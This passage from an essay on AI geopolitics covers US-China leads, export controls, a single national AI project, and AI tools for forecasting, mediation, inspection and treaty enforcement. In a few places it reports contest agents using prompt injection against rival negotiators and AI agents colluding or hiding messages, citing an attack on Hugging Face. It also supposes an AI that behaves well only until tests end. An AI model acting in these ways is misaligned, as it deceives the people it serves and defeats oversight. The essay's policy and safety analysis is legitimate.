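Aschenbrenner thought it would matter greatly whether the United States led China by one or two years or by only one or two months. Amodei's estimate of that lead, usually 6 to 12 months at most, falls in between. No American company has a secure lead of even that size over its American rivals, so the country could use its lead for safety work only under a rule that binds all of them. And if the United States is nine months ahead and uses six of those months for safety work, it has only three left with which to persuade China that competing is hopeless. Theft of the best model's weights could also wipe out much of the lead in a day, which is one reason Aschenbrenner emphasized security so much.

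Export controls are the main tool for lengthening the lead. Since October 2022 the United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, though it has changed the limits several times. In the earlier example, a rival with half the leader's hardware fell 21 months behind. With a tenth of the hardware, it would need 170 months to do what the leader did in 17, and would end up 13 years behind.

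That figure assumes the rival can't copy the leader's discoveries or evade the controls, but smugglers have already brought large numbers of chips into China. Controls also work slowly, because they stop new deliveries but leave existing chips in place. And they give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which could make later controls useless.

Chip export controls can also make a rival less willing to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because the West relies heavily on Taiwanese chips. Tighter controls would leave China with less to lose from a war that closed Taiwan's chip factories.

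Hendrycks and colleagues want export controls mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and rogue states. Sellers would need a licence that named each buyer. Trusted buyers could be exempt if they reported every resale or move, and officers would check the chips' locations against the records. These records would give a future treaty an inventory to start from. Controls meant to hold China back make such an inventory harder to compile, because Chinese buyers learn to hide the chips they have.

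### Would the leader stop, and would rivals wait?

The history of the atomic bomb gives little reason to expect a leader to stop. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else carried on. In AI, an American government that had told voters for years that it must win would have to announce that it was slowing down just as it was winning.

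In 2026, Anthropic gave up much of its lead by holding back Mythos, which shows that a leader can restrain itself. But Anthropic could decide this without asking voters or generals, and Trump was still refusing to slow AI development that September.

Rivals would have to wait while all this happened. Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. The commitment problem is worst at this point, because China would have almost no means left to enforce the promise.

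Delaney finds it hard to imagine any American promise that would still bind after the United States had become dominant. One possibility he raises is that developers could build the promise into their AI models, instructing them never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to limit itself this way, and China would also need some way to check that the rule was really there. Another reason for patience, Delaney suggests, is that a country certain to win a war might still decide that it would lose too much by fighting. If subduing China meant losing trade or risking an American city, the United States might leave it alone.

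A local take-off gives the leader the long lead that this strategy needs, but it also gives rivals their strongest reason not to wait. In a broad take-off, nobody has a long enough lead for it. The strategy is more likely to end in an agreement if the leader offers terms while its rivals can still refuse them. Amodei's 2026 plan goes some way towards this, because the democracies would slow down before they had won.

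### One project instead of several

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a new Manhattan Project to build advanced AI. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought leaned against the general idea of a single Western project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), mainly because it would concentrate power.

A single project would end the race among American companies, which are each other's closest rivals, but not the race with China, which it might intensify. The project could also move faster than any company does now. If three equal developers pooled their chips, and progress were again proportional to the number of AI researchers, the 17 months would shrink to less than six. But bureaucracy and the lack of competition could slow it down. Merging the companies therefore does little for safety unless whoever runs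 the project wants to use the extra capacity for caution.

The effect on security is also uncertain. Guards would have fewer places to protect, and intelligence agencies would help, but a project that held everything would attract more determined attacks, and probably sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a desert compound that satellites could watch and missiles could reach. A large share of the top researchers it would need are Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to treat such a project as a bid for dominance, which they think would typically lead to extreme escalation.

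The greater worry is that a single project would concentrate power. At present, a company or official who misuses advanced AI has to reckon with others who have systems nearly as good, but whoever controlled the only project would have no such rivals. Companies can merge fairly quickly, but breaking up the project later would require the consent of people who had become very powerful by running it. The government could get some of the benefits without a merger by holding every developer to the same security standards and the same limit on pace, and placing evaluators inside each one. This would ease the domestic race and keep the companies as a check on one another.

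In a local take-off, one company's project might become the only one that matters without anyone planning it, and the government would then have to decide who should control it. In a broad take-off, a merger could create a concentration of power that competition would have prevented. A national project might make a later agreement easier to keep, since the government would know what its developers were doing and could order them to stop, but it would also give officials a personal stake in the programme they were promising to restrain.

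An international project could reduce the foreign reaction by including other countries. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed one in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. One highly secure institution would build advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. This would take a treaty at least as demanding as MIRI's, so it can't replace an agreement.

A project among allies would be easier to start. Forethought has suggested Intelsat as a model, which the United States and a small group of other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American member began with about 61% of the shares. Under the permanent agreement, which took until 1971 to negotiate, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. The United States had the best technology but needed foreign partners for a worldwide network, much as an American AI project would need them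 for its chips. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network. China joined in 1977, thirteen years after the founding, and a take-off would probably allow far less time than that.

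## Could AI systems help people coordinate fast enough?

Intelsat's members took seven years to turn its founding arrangement into a permanent agreement. A take-off would leave much less time, but the AI driving it could also help people agree faster. If a developer can run millions of AI researchers, a foreign ministry could run thousands of AI analysts, drafters and inspectors. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes what this help might look like and suggests that it may be close to necessary, since competition otherwise pushes developers to go as fast as they can. For this to work, AI has to become useful to diplomats before AI research becomes too fast to control, and rival governments have to be willing to rely on it.

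### Agreeing on the odds

Two developers that disagree about their odds of winning may find no deal that both will accept. In the earlier insurance example, each developer valued a share of the outcome at the square root of that share, so the smallest share it would accept was the square of its chance of winning. Two developers who each thought they had an 80% chance would each demand at least 64% (0.8 × 0.8). If a forecast they both trusted lowered each estimate to 70%, each would accept 49% (0.7 × 0.7), and they could split the outcome equally. The forecast would only have to shift both estimates a little, and it could still be badly wrong, since the two chances add up to 140%.

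Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes how people could ask about the future the way they now use a search engine, and get answers as good as those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. An adviser could explore how a rival might respond to an offer before anyone made it.

AI has come close to that standard on ordinary questions. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test, and the best language model scored 0.101. The score is the average squared error, so zero is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The institute projected from the trend that AI would catch up around the end of 2026.

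Whether people will lose control of AI is a harder question, because nobody has a track record on it. In a tournament that the same institute ran in 2022, superforecasters and AI experts argued for months about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but the superforecasters' median answer was still 0.38% and the experts' 3%. AI forecasts will probably do more to settle narrower disputes, such as how soon a model will pass a given test or how many chips a country will have next year.

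### Searching for a deal

In Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate that learns the party's preferences. The delegates talk to a neutral AI mediator, which looks for terms that every party would like and sends proposals back to the people in charge. This could help with complicated bargains, which have too many possible versions for people to go through. With 20 issues and three options for each, there are about 3.5 billion possible packages.

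The mediator can find the best package only if it has accurate information about what the parties want, and they have reasons to mislead it. A government that pretends to care little about chips can ask for more in return for accepting them. Forethought acknowledges that, according to known mathematical results, no mediator can remove this temptation completely without giving up many good deals. AI can therefore reduce the work of bargaining much more easily than it can remove the private information that Fearon blames for some wars.

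*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested AI mediation on 164 people in a made-up dispute over a basketball jersey. Each person played the seller, and an AI played a buyer who wanted a refund. They could also bargain over apologies and bad reviews. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, an untrained person mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator.

One side walked away in 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those with a human mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The experiment would have needed about 800 disputes in each group to reliably detect a real gap of seven points.

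The AI did better on other measures. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Sellers also expressed less anger, fear and sadness after its messages, though another AI scored these emotions. When the two sides cared about different things, the disputes it mediated seemed to end in deals with a higher total value, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

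The experiment was very different from rivalry between states. Both the human and AI mediators could see the parties' stated priorities, which governments try hard to hide. Sellers could lose at most a three-dollar bonus, and nobody had to worry about whether the other side would keep the deal next year. The human mediators were also novices, so the experiment provides little evidence about how AI compares with an experienced diplomat.

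For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues ran a contest in which AI agents designed by the entrants negotiated with each other more than 100,000 times. Friendly agents tended to do well. But some entrants used *prompt injection*, putting instructions in a message to make the other side's AI obey them. A foreign ministry using AI negotiators would have to expect the same from a rival's intelligence service.

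AI may be easier to accept when preparing for talks. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI that questions each side separately before they meet and writes a report for the human mediator. Two studies in the paper, both about a conflict between roommates, compare the AI with a human mediator. A delegation could use a similar system to work out its priorities without telling the other side anything.

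### An inspector that can forget

Baker and colleagues want inspectors to account for all large-scale computing, which would produce far more readings than people could study. AI could review them continuously, but it would make errors. If it checked a million computing jobs a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, inspectors would have 100 false alarms a day to investigate and could easily miss a real violation among them.

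AI could also ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy, because people can erase an AI inspector's memory after it has seen a rival's secrets, which they can't do with a human inspector. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, proposes using a capable model as a trusted third party that would keep no memory of the task and have strict limits on its inputs and outputs. In Forethought's version, an AI auditor reads all of a company's records and requests anything that seems to be missing. It then answers only the agreed questions, reports how confident it is that nobody tried to deceive it, and deletes the data.

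The cryptographic methods discussed earlier can confirm that a file hasn't changed, but an AI could exercise judgement. It could read what thousands of automated researchers are working on and assess whether they are serving customers or designing a more capable model, which power meters can't show.

Duddu and He (2026) built a small version in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They ran language models inside a protected part of the hardware that keeps other software out and signs a proof of which code it is running. They trained the models not to repeat secrets, and a separate monitor rewrote any answer that would have revealed one. In tests on three uses, very little leaked, and the models' performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. Keeping the data encrypted throughout would be much slower, at hundreds of seconds per token. Even at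 100 seconds per token, a one-page report of 700 tokens would take about 19 hours.

However, Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer. They also leave out side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Companies with a common supplier might accept these conditions, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept them for an American chip.

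The inspected party could also show the AI false records, and even an honest inspection could help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that some checks could reveal previously unknown properties of a model, which the rival might use to improve its own systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that an AI inspector trusted by both sides would be very useful, but that it depends on favourable developments in AI. Whistleblower programmes and interviews, by contrast, have strong precedents.

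### AI systems that carry out a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use AI agents that follow orders except when an order would break a particular treaty. Agents without this exception could make treaties harder to keep. An agent that serves its government without regard to the law might break a treaty without being told to, and other countries couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered it. A human official might leak the story to a newspaper or be deterred by the threat of prosecution, but such an agent wouldn't. The article cites experiments in which people cheated more when they could delegate a task to AI, and machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did.

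A treaty of this kind could forbid AI agents from taking part in uncontrollably rapid AI research. If a developer wanted to break the limit, its own automated workforce would then refuse to help. This goes further than Delaney's idea of building a promise not to overthrow foreign governments into AI models, because the treaty could cover anything the parties agreed on.

But even with treaty-following agents, each government would still have to check that the other was using the agents it had promised to use and had no secret ones without the restriction. Inspectors might be able to do this by examining a few models instead of following everything those models did. Somebody would also have to decide what the treaty meant in unclear cases.

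*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) discusses a more ambitious possibility, in which rivals who disagree about a great deal could jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise between them, and then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. This would address the commitment problem directly, because the leader couldn't go back on its promise later if a jointly built AI held the military power.

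Finnveden and colleagues call this speculative, and they assume that people have solved alignment, which nobody has done yet. They suggest ways to test an AI's loyalty. Other AI systems could put copies of it through many simulated crises, examine its internal computations, and regularly restore it to a version they had already tested. An AI could still behave well until it saw something its testers couldn't fake, such as the answer to a mathematical problem that nobody could solve during the tests.

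An enforcer that worked too well would also be dangerous. Finnveden and colleagues think that AI-run institutions could keep to their goals for millions of years, so a hurried compromise might become permanent. They think it is plausibly good for such an institution to resist all change except through agreed processes such as democratic voting. Rivals would at least need to include a procedure for amending the deal.

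Anyone who can make unbreakable promises can also make unbreakable threats. In Forethought's *Project Ideas*, Lukas Finnveden notes that the traditional advice of game theory is to commit to something crazy before your opponent does, so that the opponent has to give in. If both governments followed this advice, their AI systems could carry out threats that neither government wanted carried out. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would escalate to war at "between 1 in 3 and even", and it ended because leaders on both sides could still back down.

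### Which ability comes first?

These tools help only if they are ready before AI research accelerates too far, and there is good reason to expect them later than that. An AI can test a change to a program within minutes, so developers can train it on millions of attempts. Treaties are rare, and it can take years to learn whether one has succeeded. Companies also gain more from automating their own research than from automating diplomacy, and Forethought expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses.

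The delay could use up most of the time available. In the 17-month timetable discussed earlier, the first three doublings of software efficiency take about ten and a half months. If AI became good enough to help with a treaty only then, about six and a half months would remain before progress was ten times as fast as today. That is barely enough time for a negotiation as long as the one over the Washington–Moscow hotline.

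However, AI can be useful without being a brilliant diplomat. Today's models already summarise documents, compare drafts and translate technical reports fairly well, so the early tools are likely to be ones that save officials work. Using AI as an inspector or enforcer would change what governments can promise each other, but that requires much more reliable AI.

### The parts that stay slow

If the delay comes from politics, even perfect drafting would leave most of it in place. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement takes 36 months, of which analysis and drafting take 12. If AI does that work ten times as fast, the total falls to about 25 months, still longer than the 17 months in the timetable. To meet the timetable, leaders and legislatures would also have to cut the other 24 months by about a third.

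*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration to a century in which people were awake for one hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help people use that time better, but people would still have to read the advice, argue about it and persuade their colleagues. The US Senate would have to vote on a treaty, and inspectors would have to travel to data centres and install equipment. Some proposals for managing an intelligence explosion don't seem to allow for these delays. *Project Ideas*, for example, includes the idea of a constitutional convention of 1,000 people from around the world, with a first round lasting a year.

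Legislatures could save time by approving in advance a range of terms that officials may agree to. But an official who accepts whatever an AI recommends within that range has handed the decision to the AI, and the public might reasonably refuse to be bound by the deal.

### Whose AI would it be?

If each side brings its own AI to the talks, the leader will probably have the better one. The follower may then suspect, perhaps correctly, that every clever compromise contains a trap. If both use the leader's AI, the follower also has to worry about hidden instructions. A safer choice might be an older open-weight model that both governments can examine and run on their own computers. It would be less capable, but both sides would have the same model. Neither could be certain that it had no hidden flaws, because people still have a poor understanding of how large models work internally.

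The leader can also use these tools without making any agreement. It could use good forecasts to see how rivals are likely to react to a bid for dominance, and AI monitoring could help it catch its own whistleblowers. Forethought accepts that confidential coordination tools could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. It still expects that speeding up some versions would do more good than harm, partly because people will probably build these tools anyway. That seems right for tools that work in public, such as debate summaries that anyone can check, but much less certain for tools whose main feature is secrecy.

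AI agents may also coordinate in ways nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. If two governments let their agents exchange millions of messages, no person could read them all, and the agents might settle on terms that suited neither government. The risk is probably greater if both sides use copies of the same model, because the copies may share the same faults. Negotiators could require the agents to write in plain language, keep the exchanges short enough for people to review, and have separate systems look for hidden messages, though these precautions would use up some of the time the agents saved.

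### What people could build now

Governments could start using AI to prepare for talks while leaving the negotiating to people. Officials could have it draft several versions of an agreement for a 30-day pause, look for loopholes in each, and explain the technical terms in English and Chinese. It could also sort incident reports from companies so the staff of the planned channel between Washington and Beijing see the most serious ones first. Mistakes would be fairly easy to correct, because a person would check the AI's work before anyone acted on it.

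Researchers could test AI mediators on harder cases than a disputed refund. They could give experienced negotiators secret instructions, let them lie to the mediator, and include a party that expects to become much stronger halfway through the talks. Negotiations between invented countries would be more informative than replays of real ones, such as those over the 1963 test ban, because the models' training data includes how the real ones ended.

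Companies could try AI inspection before governments do. Anthropic's rivals can't see the redacted evidence behind METR's estimate of the company's pace, so they have to take the estimate on trust. An AI auditor could read the full evidence and tell OpenAI only whether it supported the estimate. The two companies could jointly choose the model and the questions, and METR's staff, who have already seen the evidence, could check the auditor's answer. If the auditor failed, the companies would lose some commercial secrets, while a failure in a first trial between governments could expose military secrets.
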